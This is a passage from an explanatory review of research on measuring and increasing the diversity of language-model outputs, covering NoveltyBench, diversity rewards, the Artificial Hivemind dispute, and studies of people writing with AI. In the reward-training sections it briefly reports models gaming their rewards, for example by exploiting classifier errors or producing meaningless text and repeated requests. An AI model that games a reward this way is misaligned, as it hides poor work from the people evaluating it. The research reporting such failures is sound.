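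All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table does not show how current chatbots perform. *AlienBench* (2026) tests models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra for what it calls structural novelty, but *NoveltyBench* has no scores for these models.

### Eight people and one model asked eight times

Eight of NoveltyBench's authors answered each of the 100 handwritten prompts once. Their answers were more varied than eight answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro. The eight people named eight different cars when asked for the best car to get in 2023, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers the paper prints.

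Zhang and colleagues regard the human figure as a lower limit because all eight people worked or studied at one university. But the participants knew what the benchmark was for, which may have encouraged unusual answers. The comparison is also between a group of people and a single model. The researchers point out that one person asked eight times would probably name the same car each time.

Neither telling a model to be "a producer of unique answers" nor paraphrasing the prompt helped much. Asking for a different answer while the earlier ones stayed in the conversation worked much better. All three models then roughly matched the variety of the human answers, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro exceeded the human utility score. But this only helps a user who keeps asking, because people who each ask once still get only first answers.

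A method from the company Sakana AI keeps the answers independent. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string of characters and then use it to choose or construct an answer. With eight answers per prompt, DeepSeek-R1's distinct score on the handwritten prompts rose from 4.70 to 6.19, even though the comparison prompt also asked for diversity. On the creative prompts, it rose from 4.60 to 5.90, and utility rose from 5.61 to 6.44.

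For the creative prompts, DeepSeek-R1 mostly made a template and filled in its details with parts of the string. Two stories built this way could share a plot and differ only in details, so the gain depends on how well the classifier ignores details that don't matter.

### How much judgement is left?

The classifier does not rate creativity, so the distinct score fits the definition of a judge-free measure. But deciding whether a user would "benefit" from a second answer requires some idea of what users want. A poetry editor might want both the librarian answer and the archivist answer, while someone who needs a line for a birthday card would not.

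The definition also implies that an answer should be appropriate, which the count may not capture. Gibberish is useless to a user, so under the definition it should never start a new group. But a classifier trained to compare two answers will probably detect only that the gibberish is different. This may be why the smallest Llama scored so well.

A classifier trained on human labels has an advantage over a chatbot asked for a verdict each time, because the classifier's standard is fixed and other researchers can reproduce it. However, a model trained or prompted to score higher may exploit the classifier's mistakes.

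### Using the classifier as a reward

Optimizing a model for a measure is a harder test of the measure than correlating it with readers' ratings, because the model can learn any shortcut that raises the score. If readers then find the model's writing more original, the measure is probably detecting something they care about.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, used the human labels from *NoveltyBench* in this way. Their method, DARLING, has a model write eight answers to a prompt and makes the answers with the highest rewards more likely in future. The reward is

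reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from this one.

Another model trained on human preferences rates the quality of each answer. If two of four jokes are equivalent, each of them differs from two of the other three, so one with a quality of 0.9 scores 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. A joke that differs from all the others scores 0.7 with a quality of only 0.7. The order of the answers doesn't affect the scores because the rule compares every pair.

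The original classifier could read only 512 tokens, too few for a pair of long stories, so Li and colleagues trained a version that reads 8,192. They then trained two Llama models on 10,000 requests to ChatGPT:

| Model and training | Distinct | Different 4-grams | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before | 5.28 | 93.9% | 636 |
| Llama 8B, quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% | 659 |
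| Llama 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 96.0% | 905 |
| Llama 70B, before | 2.95 | 91.7% | 737 |
| Llama 70B, quality only | 2.31 | 94.6% | 1261 |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 95.3% | 1531 |

For the smaller model, DARLING mainly prevented a loss of distinct answers. Training for quality alone cut the number of distinct answers by about three-fifths but hardly changed the share of distinct 4-grams. In the larger model, that share rose as the number of distinct answers fell, so an n-gram score would not have shown the drop in either model.

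When the researchers rewarded new 4-grams instead of new groups, the smaller model's distinct score reached only 3.59. On maths problems, the 4-gram reward led models to switch languages or remark on how hard the problem was, which produced new phrases but no new solutions.

The rise in the distinct score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reward and the benchmark both use classifiers trained on the same labels. The creative-writing ratings are more independent, since they come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which compared stories and scored them against a list of criteria. The smaller model did best on "Interesting and Original" and "Avoids Cliche", although its training had rewarded differences within a set of answers, not the originality of any one answer. But model judges have often disagreed with readers.

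One of the paper's examples suggests that a model could raise its diversity count by varying its reasons rather than its answers. A user asks for a single shop to try for a leather wallet and doesn't want to hear the thought process. Before training, the larger model answered "Amazon" four times. Afterwards it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several lines of unwanted reasons. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but a user might see them as the same suggestion.

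### Value and originality from the model's own probabilities

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, proposed a reward that needs neither human labels nor a separate judge of quality. Both later worked with Tutone on the comparison of automatic scores with readers' ratings. Their context-based score for value and originality, CoVO, has two parts:

CoVO = ln p(request | answer) − ln p(answer | request).

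The first term tests appropriateness and is high if a model could easily guess the request from the answer. The second raises the score of answers the model would be unlikely to give. In practice, the researchers average each term over its tokens and measure each token's probability relative to that of the most likely token.

If the request is for a poem about the sea, a conventional poem might get −0.5 for value and 0.4 for originality, a total of −0.1. A stranger poem that is still clearly about the sea might get −0.7 and 1.5, a total of 0.8. Gibberish might get −5 and 4, a total of −1. The score excludes gibberish only if the loss of value outweighs the gain in originality, and Franceschelli and Musolesi found that it didn't always do so. Some models learned to write meaningless text, while others repeated the request, which made the request very easy to guess from the output.

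On the 100 handwritten prompts from *NoveltyBench*, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama with this reward raised its distinct score from 4.31 to 8.71. Utility stayed at about 3.9, though having far fewer repeats should have raised it if the answers had kept their quality. The weights in the formula imply that the average reward of a counted answer fell from at least 5.6 to at most 5.0. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model gave a better balance, with a distinct score of 7.13 and a utility of 4.88. The gains were smaller for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose distinct score rose from 3.62 to 4.52 without the penalty.

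An experiment with poems shows the same trade-off without a reward model. Franceschelli and Musolesi compared poems by another Llama model with about 84,000 public-domain poems. Training reduced the longest copied passage from 149 tokens to 8, but it also reduced the share of poems that kept to the requested line structure from 36% to 8%. With the penalty, that share was 30% and the longest copied passage was 16 tokens. They leave for future work whether people find the trained model's poems more original.

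### Evolving a set of instructions

Changing a model's instructions can also make its answers more varied without any training. *One Model, Many Modes* searches for ten system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's request. The chatbot then uses one at random for each answer.

A language model proposes new instructions, and the program measures how much each one changes the probabilities of the words in short answers. It compares each candidate with the default instruction and those already chosen, and keeps the candidate whose smallest distance from any of them is largest. If candidate A is at distances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 from three existing instructions and B is at 0.2 from all three, the program keeps B, because A nearly duplicates one of them. Candidates must also pass a quality threshold, since an instruction to write nonsense would change the probabilities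 a lot.

The researchers tested the method on 100 *NoveltyBench* prompts, among other tasks, but had a model judge score the answers from 1 to 5 instead of counting groups. For a small Qwen model, diversity rose from 1.87 to 3.47 and novelty from 1.00 to 3.48, while quality fell from 3.73 to 3.49. Novelty here means distance from the model's ordinary answers, so those answers score about 1 by definition.

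Much of this gain was possible without the search. Ten instructions that a language model wrote in one go, with no selection, scored 3.30 for diversity, 3.69 for novelty and 3.48 for quality. On these prompts, they scored about as well as the evolved set for all three models in the study. The search helped more on other tasks, such as continuing novels and speeches.

The diversity scores are also the least reliable. When five model judges scored the same 95 sets of answers, their agreement on diversity was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge used in the main experiments scored diversity 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on average than the other four. *One Model, Many Modes* calls for human studies of how closely such scores match readers' judgements.

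### Asking people after training

Human raters did compare the results in Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*. The training data consisted of 42,058 pairs of answers that people had written for creativity tests, with the answer that raters found more creative marked as the better one. Ordinary preference training makes a model more likely to write the better answer in each pair. The new method gives some pairs more influence by multiplying each pair's effect by

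weight = diversity + novelty + surprise + quality,

where each term is a score for the better answer, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Researchers can leave out any of the four. A pair whose better answer scores 0.8 on the first three counts four times as much as one whose better answer scores 0.2.

Diversity is an answer's average embedding distance from other good answers to the same prompt, surprise is its perplexity, and quality is its score from a reward model. Novelty is based on DSI, the average semantic distance between the answer's words, and measures how far the answer's DSI is from the usual DSI for that prompt. A gap in either direction counts, so an unusually monotonous answer also scores as novel.

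On *NoveltyBench*, the trained models had higher distinct scores than GPT-4o and the other chatbots in the comparison. The researchers also noticed more unsafe or toxic answers, even to prompts that didn't ask for them. One possible cause is that the training data included tests of "malevolent creativity".

For the human test, 15 people compared pairs of sentence endings without knowing that machines had written them, and chose the more creative one. The model trained with diversity, novelty and surprise beat all four alternatives, including GPT-4o. The most informative comparison is with a model trained on the same pairs without the extra weights. Both models had learned from human creativity ratings, so the readers' preference is evidence that adding the computed scores helped. The model did slightly worse with readers when its training also included the quality score.

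The evidence is thin, however. The 320 comparisons covered 20 pairs of models, with 16 comparisons per pair, and two equally good models would split 12 to 4 or wider about 8% of the time. The raters agreed only moderately, at 0.46. Ismayilzada and colleagues also showed them only the best four of each model's 16 answers to each prompt, ranked by the same kinds of automatic score. Readers might have been less impressed by a typical answer, especially if the extra weights made the model's output more uneven.

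Readers also saw one ending from each model at a time, so they couldn't tell whether a model's answers had become more varied. The experiment in which people rated sets of five stories comes closer to testing that. It included DDPO, the version of Creative Preference Optimization with diversity as the only term in the weight. Readers found DDPO's sets barely more varied than a rival method's and of much lower quality.

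## The Artificial Hivemind study and the dispute over its baseline

Training and new instructions can make one model's answers more varied. Using another company's chatbot can also add variety, but only if the chatbots differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 70 models and found that their answers to open-ended requests were very similar. Its main evidence is the cosine similarity of the answers, and other researchers have since disputed what a high similarity means.

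### Fifty answers from every model

The requests came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o classed 26,070 of about 37,000 short English requests as open-ended, meaning they have many good answers. More than half of these asked for creative content. The main experiment used 100 open-ended requests that people had checked.

Each model answered each request 50 times, and Jiang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity over the resulting 1,225 pairs of answers. For the 25 models they discuss in detail, this average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases and 0.9 in 44%. Answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, so 0.8 looked very high.

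Min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety, didn't solve the problem. It rules out any word less than a tenth as likely as the model's first choice, which allows a higher temperature without producing gibberish, but 61.2% of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, though this is less surprising because one company made both.

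The researchers then pooled the 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of the 25 models, and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. On average, about eight models had written those 50. If every model had its own distinctive kind of answer, all 50 would come from one model.

The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The researchers reduced each answer's embedding to two numbers so they could plot all 1,250 answers. They described two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

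### What similarity should we expect?

A reanalysis in September 2026 challenged the use of answers to different requests as a baseline. One pair of such answers consists of a blurb for an invented religion and a prediction of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same request would be more similar than that pair, no matter who wrote them, because they share a topic, a format and some vocabulary.

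The critics therefore measured how similar answers to the same request are when they express different ideas. They used 50 of the requests and the original answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 requests and sorted them by main idea. For all 50 requests, a program also grouped the answers' embeddings into clusters, and the critics compared answers from different clusters.

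| Pair of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (Claude's labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |

"Time is a river that carries us downstream" and "time is a thief that steals our hours" are different ideas, but a similarity of 0.72 between them would be normal. Suppose that two river metaphors have a similarity of 0.90. In a large set of answers, two-thirds use the river and each of the others uses a metaphor of its own. Two randomly chosen answers are then both about rivers 4/9 of the time, so the average similarity is

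4/9 × 0.90 + 5/9 × 0.72 = 0.80.

This set averages 0.8 even though a third of its answers contain an idea that no other answer has. A set containing only loosely paraphrased river metaphors could have the same average.

In the original study, however, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The critics accept that this excess is real.

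The size of the excess is uncertain, partly because the 61.2% may be a share of requests rather than pairs. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a share of pairs, but their charts show the share of requests whose average similarity falls in each range. If it is a share of requests, it should be compared with the share of requests whose different-idea pairs typically exceed 0.8. That share is 22% with clusters and 7% with Claude's labels, so 61.2% would be roughly three or nine times as high. The ninefold figure depends on a single request out of 15.

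The two kinds of pair also differ in whether the same model wrote both answers. The original study's 61.2% figure comes from pairs written by the same model, while the different-idea pairs are drawn from a pool of 43 models, so most of them pair answers from two different models. A model's style might make its answers more similar even when their ideas differ. Style made almost no difference when the requests were different, with a median similarity of 0.111 within a model and 0.109 between models, but it could still matter when the answers share a topic.

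Writing habits shared by all the models would have the opposite effect, making the excess look smaller than it is. Models wrote both answers in every different-idea pair, so shared habits would raise the critics' baseline.

Cosine similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers share an idea. In the reanalysis, a pair that shared an idea had a higher cosine similarity than a pair that didn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Tevet and Berant had already found that people were better than embeddings at detecting differences in content.

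The original study includes 31,250 human ratings of how good the answers were. The raters didn't judge how alike the answers were, so their ratings can't show where the threshold should be. The ratings are more useful for testing model judges. Twenty-five people rated each answer or pair of answers, and model judges' scores agreed less with theirs when the answers were of similar quality. Some of this drop is inevitable, because correlations shrink when the scores cover a narrower range.

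The count of eight models also lacks a clear baseline. The critics calculate that 50 answers drawn at random from the 1,250 would come from about 22 models, so eight is closer to the result for completely distinct models than for a random draw. But the count can be low even when every model has the same idea. If one model wrote the same sentence about a river 50 times, and the other 24 also wrote about rivers but varied their wording, the 50 most similar answers would all come from the first model and the count would be one.

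### How many metaphors for time?

The plot of time metaphors discards most of the information in the embeddings. When the critics made a similar plot from the 43 models' answers, its two dimensions captured only 18% of the variation. Answers that look close together in the plot may therefore be far apart in the full embeddings. Clustering methods that used more of the information found between 4 and 44 clusters at their main settings, though some coarser settings did give two. These results vary too much to show how many ideas the answers contain.

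Reading the answers is more informative. Claude Fable 5 read 2,150 of the original answers and 750 new ones, and recorded everything that each answer compared time to. The new answers came from 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Time as | Original answers (43 models) | New answers (15 models) |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
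| A weaver or tapestry | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| A sculptor | 1.3% | 18.4% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85% of the new ones and 92% of the original ones used the river.

The critics are right that there weren't two main metaphors, but their correction makes the answers look more alike, because one metaphor dominates. They say they aren't claiming the answers are diverse. They also couldn't check the plotted answers directly, because the 43 models were not the 25 in the plot, and the weaver may have been more common among those 25.

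Claude did nearly all the labelling. A second copy, which saw only the text of 200 answers, judged whether each contained a river and agreed with the first on 198. Two copies of one model could make the same mistake, but it is easy to tell whether an answer contains a river.

Time was also an unusually favourable example. The critics asked the 15 newer models for metaphors about 12 topics and had Claude sort 100 answers on each topic by idea. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time, second only to change at 72%, and 23% of those about nature. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.85 for time, 0.74 for food and about 0.81 over all 12 topics, so the newer models don't seem to have become much less repetitive by this measure.

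People also compare time to a river, and philosophers have associated the metaphor with Heraclitus for more than two thousand years. If four out of five people made the same comparison, the models would be no more uniform than people on this request. The critics tried to collect human answers to three requests, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

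### One repetitive model or many similar ones?

A model can repeat itself without resembling other models. If ten chatbots each tended to use a different metaphor, ten answers from one chatbot would be similar, but single answers from each of the ten would differ.

The critics' figures make it possible to separate these two kinds of repetition. When every model gives the same number of answers, the average distance over the whole pool (counting each answer's zero distance from itself) is an exact sum:

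distance in the pool = average distance within a model + variation between models.

For the 12 topics, the average distance between answers was 0.341 in the pool and 0.191 within a model. The difference of 0.150 is the variation between models. These figures imply an average similarity of about 0.65 between answers from different models, compared with 0.81 between answers from the same model. Asking a different chatbot therefore produced considerably more variety than asking the same one again.

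Some of that variety was probably in format. When asked about time, three of the four Gemini models each offered several metaphors to choose from in more than 80% of their responses, while the OpenAI models never did. The 0.65 isn't directly comparable with the 0.71 to 0.82 in the original study, because that study covers other models and many kinds of request.

### Rewording the request

Because min-p sampling had failed to restore variety, Jiang and colleagues argued that training had to change. The critics object that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence that others would fail. They also cite an earlier reanalysis of the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors, which found no evidence that min-p makes text more varied than ordinary sampling does.

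An easier option is to change the request. The critics tested five rewordings on the same 12 topics and 15 models. In the most effective one, they told the model that it was a "poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés". This raised the average distance in the pool from 0.34 to 0.44 and the effective rank from 44 to 120. Effective rank, a relative of the Vendi Score, estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in. Longer answers can't explain the increases, because the answers to the poet prompt were about a quarter shorter than the original ones.

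Claude again sorted 100 answers per topic, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. This fits with *NoveltyBench*, which found that telling models to give unique answers barely increased the number of distinct ones.

But the count could easily have missed new ideas, because an idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 answers expressed it. A set with 60 river metaphors and 40 other metaphors that each appeared once would count as one idea, the same as a set of 100 river metaphors. The share of answers that fitted no counted idea rose from 20% to about 40%, and among the answers that did fit one, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to 34%. Some of the answers that fitted no counted idea may have been original, while others may have been too obscure to classify. The critics didn't test whether the reworded requests produced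 better or worse metaphors.

The rewordings also did not clearly move the models away from each other. The critics averaged each model's embeddings and measured how far apart the 15 averages pointed. This distance fell slightly under four of the five rewordings, including the poet instruction, although the effective rank of the averages rose. People who used the poet instruction with different chatbots would get more varied answers than before, but mainly because each chatbot's own answers had become less predictable.

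In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues make narrower claims. They present the similarity between answers to different requests as a reference for scale, not a matched baseline. They describe two visually prominent regions in a projection of the time metaphors and have softened the argument about training. These changes address some of the criticism of their interpretation, but neither they nor the critics have measured how much people's answers to these requests resemble each other.

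### Many models against many people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did compare a group of models with a group of people, using creativity tests instead of requests from chatbot users. The 102 people, recruited from an online research panel, took the Divergent Association Task, the alternate uses task with five objects, and forward flow, in which people start from a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind.

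The researchers tested 22 models, but the main comparison uses only seven, each from a different developer, so that close relatives wouldn't exaggerate the similarity. They include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. For each test or starting word, a program joined one test-taker's answers into a single text, computed its embedding, and measured its cosine distance from every other test-taker's text. These are the average distances:

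| Test | Between people | Between models |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate uses | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Forward flow | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.819 | 0.665 |

The models were much more alike than the people on all three tests. The models' individual originality scores were close to people's, slightly higher on two tests and lower on forward flow.

The study's p-values, some of them smaller than one in 10⁷⁰, exaggerate the certainty. Seven models make only 21 pairs for each starting word, and each model appears in six of those pairs, so the distances aren't independent. The gaps are large enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion about these seven models, but seven is a small sample of all models.

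The instructions may also have widened the gap on the alternate uses task, since people were asked for "creative uses" for an object but the models only for "uses", and obvious uses are more likely to coincide. Wenger and Kenett partly addressed this by telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible and promising them $200 for the highest score. The distance between models rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for humans. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the increase may not reflect greater creativity.

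Differences in phrasing also explain some of the gap. If models tend to write longer answers in the same grammatical form, their lists will look similar even when the uses differ. When the researchers kept only one-word answers, the distance was 0.850 between people and 0.708 between models, which roughly halved the gap from 0.279 to 0.142. Both distances rose, perhaps partly because shorter lists leave fewer chances for two test-takers to overlap.

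In a further test with ten objects, using models from seven companies produced almost no more variety than using five versions of Llama. The average distance was 0.445 between the unrelated models and 0.441 between the Llama versions, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result is less encouraging than the one for metaphors, where the models were newer and the answers longer.

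Wenger and Kenett also checked whether their participants might have used chatbots by comparing the answers with data that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots became common. The new participants varied slightly more than the earlier ones on two tests and slightly less on the third. If some of them did use a chatbot, it doesn't seem to have reduced the variety much. A journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026.

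The study provides the kind of human comparison missing from the dispute over the Artificial Hivemind, but only for lists of words and short phrases, so it can't show how many people would compare time to a river. It also used a different embedding model, so its distances can't be converted into similarities and compared with the 0.8 threshold.

### People and models answering the same requests

Davey, Mishra and colleagues (2026) come closer to supplying the missing baseline in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They used the same embedding model and sampling settings as Jiang and colleagues, but took their requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection in which about three people had answered each request. They had 23 models with publicly available weights answer the same requests 50 times each, in 13 languages.

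The average similarity was 0.657 between two people's answers, 0.750 between two models' answers and 0.857 between two answers by the same model. Comparing 0.750 with 0.657 is the fairest, because both figures measure the similarity between answers by two different authors.

These numbers partly support both sides of the dispute. People's answers to the same request have a similarity far above 0.11, as the critics expected. If 0.11 is also typical of unrelated answers in this collection, about 85% of the rise from 0.11 to the models' 0.750 would occur with human authors too. But the models' answers were still more alike than the people's, as the original study had claimed without testing.

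In the critics' baseline, pairs of model answers with different ideas scored 0.70 to 0.72. Pairs of answers from different people averaged only 0.657, even though some of those pairs must have expressed the same idea. The requests differed, so the gap may mean nothing, but we would expect it if a shared chatbot style had raised the critics' figures.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the models' answers tend to be longer than the human ones. A cap of 500 characters would shorten 80% of the models' answers but only 38% of the human ones, and longer answers have more room for the same standard points. When Davey and colleagues tried such a cap with a different embedding model and with a measure based on shared words, models still repeated themselves more than people resembled one another. They didn't repeat this check for the comparison between models, so length could account for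 part of the difference between 0.750 and 0.657.

The requests include general chatbot tasks as well as creative ones. All the models have public weights, so the results don't cover GPT, Claude or Gemini. People who write answers for a public collection may also try to sound like a helpful assistant, which would make their answers more alike than those of people writing for themselves.

The better a model translated into a language, the more uniform its answers in that language were, relative to people's. The gap between models and people was smallest in Basque, one of the languages the models handled worst. Poor writing could explain part of this. The pattern remained when Davey and colleagues excluded cases in which a model often answered in the wrong language, but that check would not have removed clumsy sentences in Basque. Some of the variety in languages the models handled poorly may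 therefore still be noise.

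## Similarity between texts by different users of AI

Davey and colleagues found that models' answers to a request resemble each other more than people's answers do. But people who write with a chatbot often change what it gives them, which could restore the missing variety. To test this, researchers compare texts by people who had help from AI with texts by people who wrote alone.

### Better stories that are more alike

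Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser ran the best-known comparison of this kind for *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, published in *Science Advances* in 2024. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned each writer a topic and a group. Ninety-five people wrote alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five.

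Each idea was three sentences long, and the writers couldn't copy and paste it. About 88% of the writers who could ask for an idea did so.

Another 600 people then read six stories each, one at a time, and rated them from 1 to 9 before learning which writers had used AI. The novelty score was the average of their ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score was the average of their ratings of how well the story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. About 12 people rated each story, far more than in most of the studies of readers' ratings.

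Compared with the stories by people who wrote alone, the other two groups' stories differed as follows:

| Measure | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, rated by readers | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, rated by readers | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the rest of the group | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The 8.1% increase was from about 3.8 to 4.1 on the nine-point scale. Most of the improvement came from people with low scores on the Divergent Association Task, which everyone took before writing. With up to five ideas, their stories gained 10.7% in novelty and 11.5% in usefulness, while high scorers' stories hardly changed.

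For the last row, Doshi and Hauser computed the cosine similarity between each story's embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group, then multiplied it by 100. Both increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. The AI-assisted stories were also about 4 points closer to GPT-4's ideas than the human-only stories were. Since the writers had to type every word themselves, their stories probably became more alike because GPT-4 had given them similar ideas.

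### Why readers of single stories can't see the convergence

A hypothetical example shows how both effects can occur at once. Five people each write a story about the sea, first alone and then with the option of asking a chatbot for an idea. One of them, Emil, doesn't ask, but everyone who does gets the same idea, that a sea monster is only guarding its young.

| Writer | Plot without AI | Rating | Plot with AI available | Rating |
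|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A cook plans a mutiny | 5 | The monster guards its young | 5 |
| Ben | Two sisters race to an island | 4 | The monster guards its young | 5 |
| Chidi | A boy hides in a barrel | 3 | The monster guards its young | 5 |
| Dora | A ghost ship asks for directions | 4 | The monster guards its young | 5 |
| Emil | A diver loses a ring | 4 | A diver loses a ring | 4 |

The average rating rises from 4.0 to 4.8, but the number of pairs with the same plot also rises, from zero to six out of ten possible pairs among the five writers.

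Someone who reads only Ben's second story may call its twist rare because they haven't seen Ana's. More careful readers or a larger panel wouldn't help, since each rating depends on one story and the average contains no information about how the stories relate to each other. A person or a program has to compare the stories to find the repetition.

In the real experiment, each reader saw two stories on each topic. Both stories on a topic came from writers with access to AI a little less than half the time, so few readers had much chance to notice a pattern.

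The example also shows why writers might not correct the problem themselves. Emil can raise his rating from 4 to 5 by asking the chatbot, but then all five stories have the same plot. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off.

### How much is 0.87 points?

Doshi and Hauser compare the increases with the range of similarity scores among the human-only stories, which was 8.10 points. The increases are 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The range is a slightly awkward yardstick because two unusual stories can determine it.

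If the scores follow a bell curve, a span of 8.10 among 95 stories implies a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the increases are about half a standard deviation. If we then picked one story at random from the one-idea group and one from the human-only group, the one-idea story would be closer to the rest of its group than the human-only story is to the rest of its own about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The effect is moderate, and much weaker than in the invented example.

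The raw scores are harder to interpret, because sharing a topic was enough to produce a high one. When Doshi and Hauser compared human-only stories with random GPT-4 ideas on the same topic, the average similarity was 82.85 out of 100, even though the writers had never seen the ideas. The critics of the Artificial Hivemind study also found that answers to the same request scored high. But a shared topic can't explain the difference between the groups, because the same three topics were randomly assigned in all of them. The people who wrote without AI provide the baseline that the Artificial Hivemind study lacked.

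It is less clear what the writers' stories had in common. Suppose pairs of stories with different plots have an average similarity of 80, and pairs with the same plot average 90. A rise of 0.9 points in the overall average could mean that an extra 9% of pairs share a plot, or that no plots match but all the stories are slightly closer in style. Editors would probably care much more about shared plots.

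The average embedding also mixes three topics, so a sea story is compared partly with jungle stories. This could hide some convergence among the sea stories.

### Essays written with two kinds of model

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the AI contributed only an idea. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, studied people who could insert a model's sentences into their text. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. For each topic, the writers completed ten essays alone, ten with GPT-3 and ten with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback.

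A writer who pressed the tab key got five possible continuations and could accept one, edit it or ignore them all. The two models were about equally popular. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions, and the models produced about a third of the final text.

Padmakumar and He define the homogenization of an essay as its average similarity to the other essays on its topic in the same group. One of their two similarity measures is Rouge-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. "The sea is a librarian" and "the sea was once a librarian" have the series "the sea a librarian" in common, which is four of the five words in the first line and four of the six in the second. Rouge-L combines these two fractions into a score of 0.73. The other measure, BERTScore, compares words by their embeddings, so it can also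 match synonyms.

To compare arguments as well as wording, the researchers had a language model summarize each essay as a list of about seven key points. They then grouped similar points and counted the groups.

| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization of key points (Rouge-L) | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Share of 5-grams that are different | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
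| Share of key points that are different | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |

Only InstructGPT raised homogenization significantly, by 8% compared with writing alone. The result was the same for BERTScore and for whole essays. The last row depends on how similar two points must be to count as one, but InstructGPT had the lowest share at every threshold tested.

InstructGPT made people's writing more alike and GPT-3 did not, even though GPT-3 wrote slightly more of the text. This suggests that accepting suggestions does not automatically make people write alike. InstructGPT's suggestions were less varied, which fits with other evidence that training on human preferences narrows a model's output. The parts that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so most of the convergence in this experiment came from the inserted text. Doshi and Hauser's writers could not insert a model's text.

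### People who can use a chatbot as they like

Both experiments restricted how people could use the AI, and neither rewarded them for standing out. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments without these limitations. In the first, 200 people wrote a story of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people wrote a short sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could converse freely with GPT5-Mini. Half competed for originality bonuses, while the others could earn a bonus for technical quality.

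The researchers measured similarity with seven embedding models because none is standard. Across two experiments and two kinds of reward, this gave 28 comparisons between texts by people with and without AI. The texts by people with AI were significantly more alike in 19 comparisons.

Editing removed much of the similarity. In the story experiment, 91% of the people with AI asked it for at least one complete draft. Across both experiments, embeddings showed that the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other than the final texts were. Measures of shared wording no longer showed a clear difference between final stories written with and without AI, but most embedding measures still did, so checking only for repeated phrases would have missed the AI's effect. People may have changed the chatbot's words more thoroughly than its plots or style.

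Rewarding originality made camera pitches written with AI more varied on six of the seven embedding measures, but they were still less varied than pitches people wrote alone. The effect was not statistically significant in the smaller story experiment. People competing on originality kept using the chatbot but copied less from it. In the typical camera pitch, 67% of 3-grams were taken from the AI with the originality reward, compared with 87% with the quality reward.

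In the story experiment, people who kept little of the AI's text wrote stories that were about as varied as those by people without AI. But people with strong ideas of their own may have had less reason to copy, so this doesn't prove that copying less would make writing more distinctive.

Jo and Raghavan's statistical test also allowed for dependence between pairwise similarities. Padmakumar and He's test didn't, so their result looks more certain than it is.

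### Which part of the work people do

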